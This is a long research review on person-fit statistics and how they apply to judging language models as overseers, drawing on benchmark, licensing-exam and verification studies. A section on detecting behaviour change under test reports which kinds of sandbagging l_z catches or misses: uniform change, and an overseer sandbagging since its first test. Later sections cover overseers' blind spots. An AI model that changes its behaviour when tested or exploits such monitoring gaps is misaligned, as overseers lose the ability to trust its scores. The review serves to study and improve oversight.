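Under the Rasch model, the probability of a pattern, given the number of correct answers, does not depend on ability, so we can calculate the normal curve's error exactly. Among people with three correct answers who fit the model perfectly, a cutoff meant to flag 1% flags 1.6%, and one meant to flag 0.1% flags 0.5%. The normal curve also puts the chance of passing only the three hardest items at 1 in 800 million, when the true chance is about 1 in 15,000.

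In *Methodology Review* (2001), a survey of person-fit research, Rob Meijer and Klaas Sijtsma concluded that sound methods exist for the Rasch model. For other IRT models, they found that most statistics did not follow their theoretical distributions on short or moderately long tests.

### The effect of estimating ability

The formula for l_z uses the test-taker's true ability, but we can only estimate that ability from the same answers. Drasgow and colleagues acknowledged that this made their argument that l_z is normally distributed heuristic. The usual estimate is the ability that makes the observed answers most probable, so the answers look less surprising than they would at the true ability. As a result, l_z varies less than a standard normal variable, and normal cutoffs flag too few people, even on longer tests.

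In 2001, the statistician Tom Snijders derived a correction for l_z and a broad family of similar statistics. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, gives a simpler derivation that shows where the lost variance goes. Part of any departure from the expected answers appears as a higher or lower ability estimate, leaving less to appear as misfit. The corrected variance is:

Var(l) − Var(θ̂) × [Σ Pᵢ′ ln(Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ))]²

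Here θ̂ is the estimated ability, Var(θ̂) is its variance (about 1 divided by the total information), and Pᵢ′ is the slope of the item's curve at θ̂. Dividing by the square root of this smaller variance moves l_z further from 0.

On the six-item test, the correction is zero at θ̂ = 0 because the easy and hard items cancel out. With five correct answers, the estimated ability is 2.44 and the correction removes about 43% of the variance. If the one failure is on the easiest item, the correction moves l_z from −3.5 to −4.6. Under the normal curve, the chance of a value at least this low falls from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 500,000. But if the Rasch model holds, 1 in 234 people with five correct answers fail the easiest item. The correction gets the variance right in long tests but doesn't account for the long lower tail, so here it further exaggerates how rare the pattern is.

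The problem is smaller on tests of a more usual length. Sinharay simulated people who fit a three-parameter model and counted how many the corrected statistic wrongly flagged:

| Items | Intended 1%, usual version | Intended 1%, revised version | Intended 5%, usual version | Intended 5%, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| 36 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| 72 | 1.3% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 4.5% |

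The usual version of the statistic uses the ability estimate that makes the answers most probable. The revised version uses a weighted estimate and omits an adjustment to the mean that appears in Snijders's paper. PerFit includes that adjustment. With 12 items and the same weighted estimate, the adjustment raised the false alarm rate at the 1% level from 1.2% to 1.6%.

Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024), in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics*, combined Snijders's correction with three ways to adjust for the lower tail. In their simulations, all three kept the false-alarm rate close to the intended level, and mostly below it, but detected slightly fewer inconsistent patterns. Such an adjustment seems worthwhile for a test of a few dozen items. A tester can also simulate many test-takers who fit the model and see how often each value of the statistic occurs, though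 this takes more computation.

### Infit and outfit

Researchers who use the Rasch model often report two other statistics, both based on squared differences between the actual answers and the predicted probabilities:

Outfit = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − Pᵢ)² / [Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)]

Infit = Σ (xᵢ − Pᵢ)² / Σ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)

Outfit and infit both have an expected value of about 1 when the model holds, and high values indicate misfit. For the three patterns in the first table, outfit is 0.3, 2.5 and 6.1, and infit is 0.4, 1.6 and 4.2.

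Outfit divides each squared difference by that item's own variance, which is tiny for very easy and very hard items, so one unexpected answer to such an item can dominate the result. Suppose a test has 50 items with an average variance of 0.2. Failing an item four units below the test-taker's ability adds about 1.1 to outfit but only about 0.1 to infit. Infit responds more to unexpected answers on items near the test-taker's ability. Outfit is therefore better at detecting lapses on very easy items, but one error in the answer key can double it.

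*Child development with the D-score* applies both statistics to 16,538 records of young children's developmental milestones. At the customary cutoff of 3, above which researchers often discard a record as implausible, infit flagged 43 records and outfit flagged 446 (2.7%). As Sinharay notes, infit and outfit belong to the same family as l_z, so using an estimated ability affects them too.

### Finding where the misfit lies

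All of these statistics reduce a pattern of answers to one number, whereas a person response function shows how a test-taker's chance of success changes with item difficulty. That chance should never rise as items get harder. Sijtsma and Meijer (2001), in *The person response function as a tool in person-fit research*, estimate the function by sorting the items by difficulty, dividing them into equal groups and calculating the share correct in each. For example, 80 items could be divided into eight groups of ten.

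A low share of correct answers on easy cases suggests carelessness, and a high share on hard cases suggests guessing. Overseer A's function falls from 100% on easy cases to 0% on hard ones, whereas Overseer B's rises from 89% to 100%. The function is more useful than l_z for dividing work between an overseer and people, because it shows which cases need rechecking.

The function is noisy when each group has few items. Someone with a 90% chance of getting each of ten easy items right will still score seven or lower about 7% of the time. Sijtsma and Meijer therefore test whether a rise is larger than chance would explain. Their test is conservative, so it will miss small rises.

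The method also assumes that the items have the same order of difficulty for everyone, which is not true when their discriminations differ. For example, one item might have b = 0 and a = 1, and another b = 0.5 and a = 3. At θ = 0, the chances of success are 50% and 18%, so the second item is harder. At θ = 2, they are 88% and 99%, so the first is harder. Under the model, a strong test-taker who fails only one of the two is more likely to fail the first, but ranking the items by b makes this a Guttman error.

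Six items with different discriminations can have up to 16 different orders of difficulty, depending on the test-taker's ability. This matters for AI benchmarks because their items do differ in discrimination, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. One remedy is to rank the items by how likely the test-taker is to answer them correctly, given their estimated ability. The statistic l_z avoids the problem because it uses the predicted probabilities directly.

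### What causes misfit in people

Drasgow and colleagues list many reasons why a person's score might be misleading. Examinees may score too high because they memorised some answers beforehand or copied from a much abler neighbour. They may score too low because they put a block of answers in the wrong rows, took the test in an unfamiliar language, or worked so carefully that they ran out of time for some easy items. Some also read an easy question in an unusual way and reason well to an answer that doesn't match the key.

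A second ability can have the same effect. If the easy items need a lot of reading and the hard ones mostly need arithmetic, a good mathematician who reads poorly will look inconsistent. Sijtsma and Meijer give this kind of mixed test as one explanation for a rising person response function. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* says that a patient's answers to a health questionnaire may vary because one part of their life is affected much worse than the rest.

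The statistic cannot identify the cause of an inconsistent pattern, because different causes can produce the same pattern. Someone who passes only the three hardest items of six might be a weak examinee who had seen those items in advance, or a strong examinee who put the first three answers in the wrong rows. The estimated ability is 0 and l_z is −6.0 in both cases, but the ability estimate is much too high for the weak examinee and much too low for the strong one.

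Finding the cause of an inconsistent pattern takes other evidence. When Drasgow and colleagues examined the answer sheets with the lowest values of a related index, they found that many came from people who had skipped a large part of the test, including easy items. Sinharay recommends using seating charts, video recordings or follow-up interviews alongside the statistics when investigating fraud. A test designed for a specific suspicion will usually be more powerful than a general person-fit statistic. For instance, an examiner who suspects that certain questions leaked can compare a person's ability on those questions with their ability on the rest. Similarly, an evaluator can compare an overseer's ability on two kinds of case, such as short and long programs.

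### How much misfit can the statistics detect?

To measure how well inconsistent answers can be detected, Drasgow and colleagues altered the answers of real SAT examinees. They replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of a person's answers with random ones to imitate a score that was too low, or marked the same share correct to imitate one that was too high. Detection improved as they altered more answers. Random answers were easiest to detect in the most able examinees and hardest in the least able, whose answers changed little as a result. Scores that were too high were easiest to detect in the least able examinees. The result for random answers is encouraging for oversight, where the main concern is an able model that fails on easy cases.

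Their SAT data also recorded which wrong option each person chose, information that right-or-wrong scoring discards. A second index that used this information was better at detecting low scores but worse at detecting high ones. *Optimal detection of certain forms of inappropriate test scores* (Drasgow and Levine, 1986) compared standardised indices with the best possible test for particular kinds of misfit. The indices were far from optimal for the low scores expected from reading problems or poor test-taking strategies. An unremarkable l_z is therefore weak evidence that someone's competence is consistent.

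Inconsistent patterns are much easier to detect on longer tests. If the same proportion of answers is affected, the average shift in l_z grows with the square root of the number of items, so a test with ten times as many items has a shift about three times as large. Gorney and colleagues simulated unmotivated examinees who guessed on the easiest items, and others who had seen the hardest items in advance. Detection improved with test length and the proportion of items affected.

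They also analysed a real licensing exam with 170 items and 1,644 examinees. The testing organisation had investigated and concluded that 48 of the examinees had probably cheated. The statistics flagged a much larger share of these 48 than of the others. But a cutoff with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 80 of the other 1,596 people, more than the number of suspected cheats, and one with a 1% rate would still wrongly flag about 16.

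The share flagged among the other examinees was higher than the intended false-alarm rate. Gorney and colleagues suggest that some of these examinees had cheated without being caught or had answered unusually for another reason. The rate could also be higher because the Rasch model fits the exam poorly.

The simulations by Sinharay and by Gorney and colleagues treat every item's difficulty as known, so they may understate the false alarms on a benchmark where difficulty is estimated from only a few dozen language models.

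### When misfit matters

An improbable pattern of answers doesn't necessarily make a score misleading. *Person Fit Statistics*, a note on Rasch measurement, argues that testers need to know how far misfit disturbs the ability estimate, not just how improbable the answers are. On the 50-item test above, failing one very easy item roughly doubles outfit but lowers the estimated ability by only about 0.1. On the six-item test, one careless slip can lower someone's score from five correct answers to four and their estimated ability from 2.44 to 1.12.

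A misleading score can also come with an ordinary pattern of answers. An examinee who copies every answer from an able neighbour will fit the model as well as the neighbour does. *Methodology Review* concludes that the value of person-fit statistics for improving measurement depends on the application, and there is no general rule for what to do with a misfitting score.

For an overseer, misfit can matter even if it hardly changes the ability estimate, because people may not recheck the easy cases. How serious failures on these cases are depends on how often they happen and how much harm they do, and l_z measures neither.

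This distinction matters more on long benchmarks, because even slight misfit becomes statistically significant with enough items. A departure from the item response model that shifts l_z by only −0.2 on average with 60 items would shift it by about −2.6 with 10,000 similar items. The overseer would be no less consistent on the longer test, so a tester should report the overseer's failure rate on easy items alongside l_z.

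## What have person-fit tests found in language models?

Person-fit statistics have shown inconsistent answer patterns in both weak and strong language models. These patterns are hard to interpret because a wrong answer key or an outdated difficulty estimate can make a consistent model look erratic. A weakness that all models share may not show up in the statistics.

### Misfit on medical questions

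*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 language models on 1,100 multiple-choice questions, 100 in each of 11 medical topics that follow the outline of the United States medical licensing exam. Its method, MedIRT, first removes questions whose results don't fit the pattern in the rest of their topic, which left 645. It then fits a separate two-parameter statistical model to each topic, so every language model gets an ability estimate and a person-fit value for each topic. The fitted statistical models correctly predicted 83.3% of withheld answers.

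Even the best models had uneven abilities. GPT-5, the strongest overall, came first in eight topics, but Kimi K2, which ranked much lower overall, beat it on communication and interpersonal skills by 2.04 to 1.05. Only 31 questions remained in that topic, so the gap is less certain than it looks.

Luo and colleagues measured person fit with a statistic called Z_h, which is the same as l_z when answers are simply right or wrong. They flagged a pattern of answers as inconsistent if its Z_h was below −1.96. Flagged patterns were most common where a model's ability in a topic was below −1, but some came from models of moderate and high ability. They also occurred at every level of accuracy.

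Most of the flagged response patterns from weak models included at least three correct answers to very hard questions, ones that fewer than a fifth of the models got right. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that these models respond to the format of a question more than its content. Lucky guesses are a simpler explanation. A model that guesses on 12 four-option questions gets three right on average. The two-parameter model doesn't account for guessing, so it gives a weak language model almost no chance of answering a very hard question correctly, and lucky guesses count towards misfit. This kind of misfit matters little for oversight, because nobody would choose such a weak model as an overseer. Strong models' errors on easy questions are a greater concern.

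### Errors that do not follow difficulty

Luo and colleagues looked for such lapses by sorting the questions into five tiers of difficulty and calculating each model's success rate in each tier, much as a person response function does. They call a model difficulty-sensitive if its success rate falls from each tier to the next harder one, and difficulty-insensitive if the rate rises at any step.

GPT-5 was difficulty-sensitive: its success rate fell steadily to 65.8% on the hardest tier. Mistral 7B, a much weaker model, was too, falling from 73.1% on the easiest tier to 2.6% on the hardest. OpenAI's Codex Mini, one of the three best models, got 88.5% of the easiest questions right but 98.1% of those in the next tier. Four of the 15 weakest models also had a success rate that rose from one tier to the next harder one. One was a version of CodeLlama, which got 9.6% of easy questions right and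 13.7% of medium ones. Its overall score of 14.8% is lower than guessing would give on four-option questions, so it probably often failed to return a valid answer, which counted as an error.

The difficulty-insensitive category is too broad to be very informative about individual models. It includes 29 of the 50 highest-ranked models, and for ten of those the rise was one percentage point or less, which chance alone could produce.

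The larger rises may come from the questions. Of the 26 highest-ranked models, 17 are in the category, and 16 of them had a higher success rate on the second-easiest tier than on the easiest. If each model had its own weak spots, the rises would probably be more scattered. Differences in discrimination could explain the pattern without any misfit. In the earlier example of two items with different discriminations, a strong test-taker had an 88% chance of answering the item with the lower difficulty correctly and a 99% chance on the other, which is close to Codex Mini's result. A few wrong answer keys among the easiest questions would have a similar effect.

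### What safety benchmarks measure

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used their calibration of eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models to find out what the benchmarks measure. They kept 5,067 of 5,255 items, removing those that didn't distinguish between models or had no valid scores. In this study, a "correct" answer is the response that earns credit on the benchmark, such as refusing a harmful request, and a model's ability is its tendency to give such responses. Because they had so few models, they relied on priors to keep the estimates stable.

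They estimated a separate ability on each benchmark, then examined which abilities rise and fall together across the 134 models with complete results. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%:

- Refusal strictness is how readily a model refuses.
- Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
- Contextual harm links a benchmark of harmful requests with one about health. Its correlation with refusal strictness was 0.65.

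These names are the researchers' own labels. A second analysis, based on individual items, clearly supported two dimensions and gave weaker support for a third.

The results on refusal show how one score can mix skill with leniency. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two had a correlation of 0.89. Ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with ability on the other two. A model that refuses more of everything therefore scores higher on the first two benchmarks and lower on the third, and an average of all three is a poor measure of whether it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. An overseer's verdicts could have the same problem, since an overseer that rejects more of everything would catch more faulty work but also reject more sound work.

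### Detecting a change in behaviour under test

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested whether l_z can detect sandbagging. The term usually refers to deliberate underperformance, but in these experiments the models were more cautious during the test than they normally would be, which raised their safety scores. Some did so on every item, some only on the category of harm where they were weakest, and some only when a particular signal was present.

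The test used 196 HarmBench items. The researchers set the cutoff so that 10% of 171 models behaving normally had l_z values below it.

| Where behaviour changed | Runs flagged by l_z | Typical change in estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| On every item | 11 of 31 (35%) | +1.69 |
| In one category | 28 of 31 (90%) | +0.24 to +0.35 |
| When a signal was present | 29 of 30 (97%) | +0.24 to +0.35 |

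A model that becomes more cautious on only some items gives a mix of cautious and normal responses, which no single ability explains well. If it becomes more cautious on every item, its responses look much like the normal behaviour of a more cautious model, so l_z usually doesn't detect the change. For the same reason, l_z would usually not detect that an overseer had become uniformly lenient.

The cutoff was −0.87, whereas the lowest tenth of a standard normal distribution lies below −1.28. A difference in this direction is expected when ability is estimated from the same answers as l_z. The theoretical cutoff would have flagged fewer runs, which is a good reason to set cutoffs from real models, as these researchers did.

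A second check compares a model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate. It caught 84% of the runs in which behaviour changed on every item. Together, the two checks caught 94–97% of each kind of run. But the second check only works if there is an estimate from when the model was behaving normally, and there is none if an overseer has been sandbagging since its first test.

These detection rates are promising but uncertain. With about 30 runs of each kind, the true rate behind the 90% figure could plausibly be from 75% to 97%. The models also changed their behaviour in response to instructions, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model trained to evade such checks could be harder to catch.

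As with the licensing exam, false alarms would outnumber real cases if sandbagging were rare. If 10 of 1,000 models sandbagged selectively, the test would flag about nine of them and 99 of the other 990. A flag from l_z is therefore reason to examine a model more closely, but not to reject it.

A third check compares a hosted model's individual answers with ones collected earlier to detect changes in the model. In one case, a model whose name had not changed disagreed with its own answers from two months before on 33.6% of the items in a truthfulness benchmark, compared with about 2% expected from repeated sampling. Anyone who uses a hosted model as an overseer would need to retest it periodically, even if the provider announces no update.

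### Wrong answer keys

Errors in a test can also produce an improbable pattern of answers. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to search seven benchmarks for wrong answer keys. In four of these benchmarks, the model has to choose the best of two or more responses, as an overseer does when grading. The other three contain mathematics and science questions.

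Their method adds a ceiling, d, to the three-parameter model:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

The ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely able model agrees with the answer key, and it should be close to 1 on a sound item. For each item, Land and Bikel fitted the curve with d = 1 and again with d = 0, then compared how well each matched the answers. If the curve with d = 0 fits better, models become less likely to agree with the key as their ability increases, which suggests that the key is wrong.

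The method flagged 874 of the 19,164 items analysed, or about 5%. Of these, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the other items. GPT-5.4 made these judgments after reading other models' arguments, so they are not fully independent of the models' own opinions. But the researchers also reviewed the most suspicious items by hand, and many of the errors are obvious. One item is about how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The key gives 150, and the right answer, 240, is not among the options.

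Faulty keys were far more common in tests of judgement than in mathematics. The method flagged less than 1% of the grade-school mathematics questions, but 21% of the items in one set about following precise instructions and 32% of those in RM-Bench Chat-Hard. Each RM-Bench Chat-Hard item pairs a very short response, which the key marks as better, with a long one that is supposed to contain an error. Some of the short responses are useless. In one item, someone asks for a program, and the short response only restates the request in a sentence, while the long one contains working code.

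These errors affect how well the item response model fits. Across 32 groups of items, its predictions tended to be worse where the method found more suspicious answer keys, with a correlation of 0.75. So when a model that judges other models' work seems inconsistent, some of that inconsistency may be justified disagreement with the answer key.

Calibration can also make a question with a wrong answer key look hard. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to the MMLU benchmark. People had checked 5,984 of its questions for errors and found faults in 374. The faulty questions had an average estimated difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the rest. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer appears to have failed a hard item, which barely affects its l_z, and a model that gives the key's answer appears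 to have solved a hard item.

### Memorised answers

Leaked questions can cause misfit much as cheating does in people. A model that has memorised the answers to some hard questions may pass them while failing easier ones, and l_z may flag it. If it has memorised the whole benchmark, it will just look very able.

Wrong answer keys can help show whether a model has seen the key, because a competent model is otherwise unlikely to give the wrong answer. Land and Bikel tested six reward models this way. Reward models score responses so that another model can learn from the scores in training. On the flagged preference items, most of which offer two responses, five of the reward models agreed with the key only 38% of the time on average. This is below chance, as expected if they tend to recognise the better response. The sixth, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the key 78% of the time.

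Skywork also ranks highly on the leaderboard of one of these benchmarks. Its training data included 40 million pairs of responses from public sources, some of which may overlap with the benchmarks. Its developers may also have tuned it for these tests, or it may share some of the biases that produced the wrong keys, such as a preference for one style of response. Land and Bikel could not distinguish between these explanations because the training data is not public. Under any of them, Skywork's benchmark score probably overstates how well it judges responses.

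### Several abilities in one test

A model can be consistent in each of two subjects and still look inconsistent on a test that combines them. Paquin and Jain estimated each model's ability on MMLU separately for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and for the remaining subjects. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.965, so for most models a single ability is a good summary. In 83.5% of the models, the two abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. Some models tuned for reasoning had much larger gaps. Qwen2-72B's STEM ability was 0.88 standard deviations above its ability in other subjects. On the combined test, such a model might do better than expected on hard STEM questions and worse than expected on easy questions about history or law, which would lower its l_z.

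Land and Bikel found a similar difference between judging and answering. Reward models tended to do better than their average on preference benchmarks and worse on factual questions, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 on the ability scale. A single overall ability score would understate how well they choose between responses and overstate how much they know.

In *A Geometric Lens on LLM Abilities Through Joint Embedding Item Response Theory*, Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that models and questions do not form a single order. They fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 112 models on ten benchmarks and allowed discrimination to be negative. For many questions, discrimination was near zero or negative, so stronger models did no better than weaker ones, or did worse. In two sets of mathematics problems, the stronger of two models also often failed problems that the weaker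 one had solved.

This rules out a strict order, in which a stronger model solves everything a weaker one does. But item response theory requires only that a stronger model have a better chance on each item. For example, on items with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, the Rasch model gives language models with abilities of 0 and 1 success rates of 50% and 73%. So even if the Rasch model held perfectly, the stronger language model would fail 27% of the items that the weaker one solved. The negative discriminations are better evidence against a single order, although chance and wrong answer keys probably account for some of them.

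As an alternative, Yao and colleagues propose JE-IRT, which represents each model and each question as a vector, an arrow with a direction and a length. A question's direction represents its topic, and its length represents its difficulty. The model's ability on that question is the length of its own vector measured along the question's direction:

P(correct) = σ(E_M · E_Q / ‖E_Q‖ − ‖E_Q‖)

E_M is the model's vector and E_Q is the question's. Suppose model A's vector is (3, 1) and model B's is (1, 3). On the question (2, 0), A's ability is 3, B's is 1, and the difficulty is 2, so A has a 73% chance of success and B has a 27% chance. On the question (0, 2), the chances are reversed, and neither model is stronger overall.

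A neural network calculates each question's vector from its text, so JE-IRT can make predictions about questions that no model has answered. When the researchers added ten models to a trained system, it predicted about 74% of the new models' answers correctly. It did almost as well with a tenth of each new model's training answers as with all of them.

JE-IRT is less suited to detecting uneven performance on near-identical cases. Yao and colleagues prove that if two questions have vectors of equal length and a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely their directions agree) of 1 − ε, the predicted chances of success can differ by at most:

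¼ √(2ε) ‖E_M‖

With ε = 0.001 and a model vector of length 5, the two predictions can differ by at most about 5.6 percentage points. If two wordings of a review case have vectors this similar, JE-IRT will predict almost the same result for both, even if an overseer always gets one right and the other wrong. The JE-IRT paper considers this smoothness an advantage, and it probably is one for predicting performance on a new topic.

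### Difficulty that depends on the model or the language

An item can also be harder for one group of models than for other models of the same overall ability. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. To look for it in MMLU, Paquin and Jain sorted models into ten bands of ability and compared the success rates of different model families within each band. They found that 42.9% of the items were at least moderately easier or harder for Mixtral models than for Llama models. The figure was 44.9% for Solar models and 30.2% for Yi models.

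If item difficulties are estimated mainly from Llama models, a Solar model may look erratic when it is typical of its own family. But these percentages may overstate the differences between families. The 1,000 models represent only 50 combinations of family and size, and many are modified versions of the same original. A quirk in one original could be repeated in dozens of its descendants and look like a property of the whole family.

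Item difficulty also changes over time. Paquin and Jain estimated it separately from 99 early models and 606 more recent ones, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83. If they had differed only by random error, the correlation would have been about 0.97. A new overseer could therefore look inconsistent partly because the item difficulties were estimated from older models.

Translation has a larger effect. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested about 100 models on translated versions of two benchmarks. It used the items whose difficulty was most stable across languages to put all the versions on a common scale. This removed the overall disadvantage of working in a language such as Swahili and left only changes specific to individual items.

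| Benchmark | Languages | Items whose difficulty differed from English | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (MGSM) | 11 | 48% | 63% (Swahili and Telugu) |
| General knowledge (Global MMLU) | 7 | 32% | 69% (Swahili) |

The average change among the affected items was equivalent to about 38 percentage points in the chance of success. Discrimination was even less stable than difficulty. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models may well be more consistent across languages.

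These changes could come from bad translations or from a real weakness in the model. A bad translation is a fault in the test, and a speaker of the language can find and correct it. But if the translation is good and the model still fails, an overseer that reviews work in Swahili will have the same weakness. In either case, someone who uses difficulties measured in English to decide which Swahili cases are safe to delegate will get many of them wrong.

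### A weakness that every model shares

All these problems can make a model look more inconsistent than it is, but calibration on other models can also hide a real weakness. An item's estimated difficulty depends mostly on how many models fail it. In the medical study by Luo and colleagues, the correlation between estimated difficulty and the share of models that failed was 0.96 to 0.98 in every topic. If nearly all models fail an item that people find trivial, calibration rates the item as hard, so failing it doesn't count as misfit.

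For example, suppose an item has a difficulty of −2 when calibrated on people's results, but only one model in ten passes it. If its discrimination is 1, calibrating it on models' results would give it a difficulty of about 2.5. The table shows how the item affects the numerator of l_z for an overseer with an ability of 1.

| Difficulty used | Overseer fails | Overseer passes |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (based on people) | −2.9 | +0.1 |
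| 2.5 (based on models) | +0.3 | −1.2 |

A failure counts strongly as misfit when difficulty is based on people, but the same failure makes the overseer look slightly more consistent when difficulty is based on models. In the second case, an overseer without the weakness would pass the item and look less consistent than the others. The question about the coffee and the pen could have this effect, because most of the tested models failed it.

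An item that every model fails may be missing from the analysis. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items that produced the same result from every model, as did Land and Bikel. Land and Bikel did inspect the 27 items on which all their general-purpose models disagreed with the key. The key was wrong in 22 of them, and in the other five neither response was clearly better. None revealed a weakness shared by all the models. This is reassuring, but the models ranged from very weak to some of the strongest, so only an extremely widespread weakness would have affected all of them.

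A mistake that only the stronger models share is more likely, and it is hard to distinguish from a wrong answer key. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and other experts checked. Land and Bikel treated its keys as correct, but their method still flagged six of the 165 GPQA questions in their analysis. On these, weaker models seemed to answer almost at random, while stronger ones settled on the same plausible answer, which the key marked wrong. The pattern would be the same whether the stronger models share a misconception or are right and the key is wrong, so someone has to work through the questions to find out.

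This limits the use of person-fit statistics for assessing an overseer. Because they compare it with other models, they can show that it has unusual weaknesses but not that it is free of common ones, which may include those of the model it is checking. Using human difficulty ratings in l_z would not fully solve the problem. Kordi and colleagues found that such ratings usually correlate only weakly with difficulty for models. Most models would therefore probably look inconsistent.

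A simpler remedy is to keep a separate set of cases that people find easy and whose answers they have checked, including any that all earlier models passed or failed. The overseer's failure rate on these cases does not depend on how other models did, and it applies directly to the cases people are least likely to recheck.

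## Does skill at a task carry over to checking it?

Most of the results so far come from models answering questions, whereas an overseer judges another model's answer. Studies that compare the two find that skill at a task carries over only partly to checking it, so people can't choose overseers from ordinary benchmark results alone. The difficulty of the problem and the strength of the supervised model also matter.

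### When checking is easier than doing

Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes about two dozen trial divisions, but checking that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives factorisation as an example of a task that is much easier to check than to do. If the same is true of language models' work, a weaker model could oversee a stronger one.

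A reliable checker would be very useful. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pooled the attempts of all the agents on the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks for agents. It found that a perfect verifier, choosing the best attempt at each task, would succeed on 98.9% of them. So for nearly every task, at least one agent succeeds, and the remaining problem is recognising which attempt is right.

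Factorisation is unusually easy to check, though, because the answer contains everything needed to confirm it. A bug report can likewise include an input on which the program fails. But an overseer that accepts a program is in effect claiming that it has no bugs, which is harder to confirm because the overseer has to search for bugs itself. A model may also ignore a shortcut and solve the whole problem again, in which case checking takes the same skill as doing the task.

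Some work has no agreed standard to check it against. Whether a comment is hateful, for example, depends partly on where one draws the line. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer ten questions about social media comments that people had already rated. They estimated how strict each rater was with an extension of the Rasch model. All nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. Reversing the order of the questions made most of the models less ready to do so, and the change was statistically significant for the four least capable. The reversal nearly halved the odds that gpt-oss-120b would choose a more hateful rating over the one below it. Results like these can show that an overseer's threshold is unusual or unstable, but not that its verdicts are wrong.

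### What makes a wrong answer hard to catch

Zhou and colleagues, a different group from the one behind ADeLe, tested GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using each as both a supervised model and an overseer. The questions covered mathematics (2,347), college-level knowledge (1,196) and reasoning about text (901). Each model attempted every question 64 times, and the researchers rated each question's difficulty by the average success rate across all the models. The overseers then judged eight of each model's answers to a question, four right and four wrong where possible, without seeing the correct answer.

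Overseers accepted right answers more often on easier questions, but how often they rejected wrong answers showed no consistent trend with difficulty. Their written reasoning suggests why they rejected right answers to hard questions. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so a mistake in their own solution could make a right answer look wrong. On hard questions, 39.1% of wrongful rejections involved such a mistake.

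Having people recheck the overseer's verdicts on hard questions would recover much of the sound work it wrongly rejected. But the overseer is about as likely to accept a wrong answer to an easy question as a wrong answer to a hard one. Fewer wrong answers to easy questions should get through, because models make fewer mistakes on easy questions.

Wrong answers were much harder to catch when they came from stronger models. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B missed 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only questions that every model sometimes got wrong, so the gap doesn't simply reflect strong models failing on harder questions. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors, whereas a stronger model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake. A miss rate measured on one model's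 errors may therefore be far too low for errors from its successor.

An overseer's own problem-solving ability also mattered, but how much depended on the question's difficulty. Accuracy in this table is the average of the share of right answers the overseer accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

| Average success rate on the questions | How an overseer's accuracy changed with its own problem-solving skill |
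|---|---|
| 10–30% | Hardly at all, except in mathematics, where it rose and then levelled off at about 65% |
| 40–50% | Rose steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| 80–90% | Rose steadily, then much faster once the overseer's own success rate passed about 90% |

On the hard questions about reasoning from text, the overseers did worse than chance.

A stronger overseer doesn't always add much more than a weaker one. Zhou and colleagues measured how much accuracy rose when they kept only the answers an overseer accepted. GPT-4o did little better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B when the questions were very easy or very hard, or when the supervised model was strong. In those cases, each overseer raised accuracy by about ten percentage points at most. Checking helped more when the supervised model was weaker. On one group of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by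 10.3 points without checking and by 2.5 points with GPT-4o as the overseer.

Most of these models are well behind today's best, and every question had a known right answer. The finding about stronger models' errors also held for models that reason at length and for Qwen3-235B, a much larger overseer, so it probably doesn't depend on the overseers being small. It is less clear whether the finding holds for long agent tasks.

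### When the overseer checks its own family's work

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models from seven families on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, competition mathematics and factual questions. They measured an overseer's usefulness by its verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. This is the expected improvement in accuracy if the supervised model kept trying until the overseer accepted an answer.

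For example, suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and the overseer accepts 90% of its right answers. If the overseer also accepts 30% of wrong answers (its miss rate), it accepts right answers on 54% of attempts and wrong ones on 12%. Then 82% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points over the model's own accuracy. With a miss rate of 80%, the overseer accepts wrong answers on 32% of attempts, and the gain falls to 3 points. Across 144 pairs of models, the predicted gains agreed well with those measured when the model had up to ten attempts.

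Models that were better at solving problems were generally more accurate overseers. But they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, presumably in part because such models share mistakes. They were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Their advantage as overseers was therefore smallest when they checked their own work and largest when they checked another family's.

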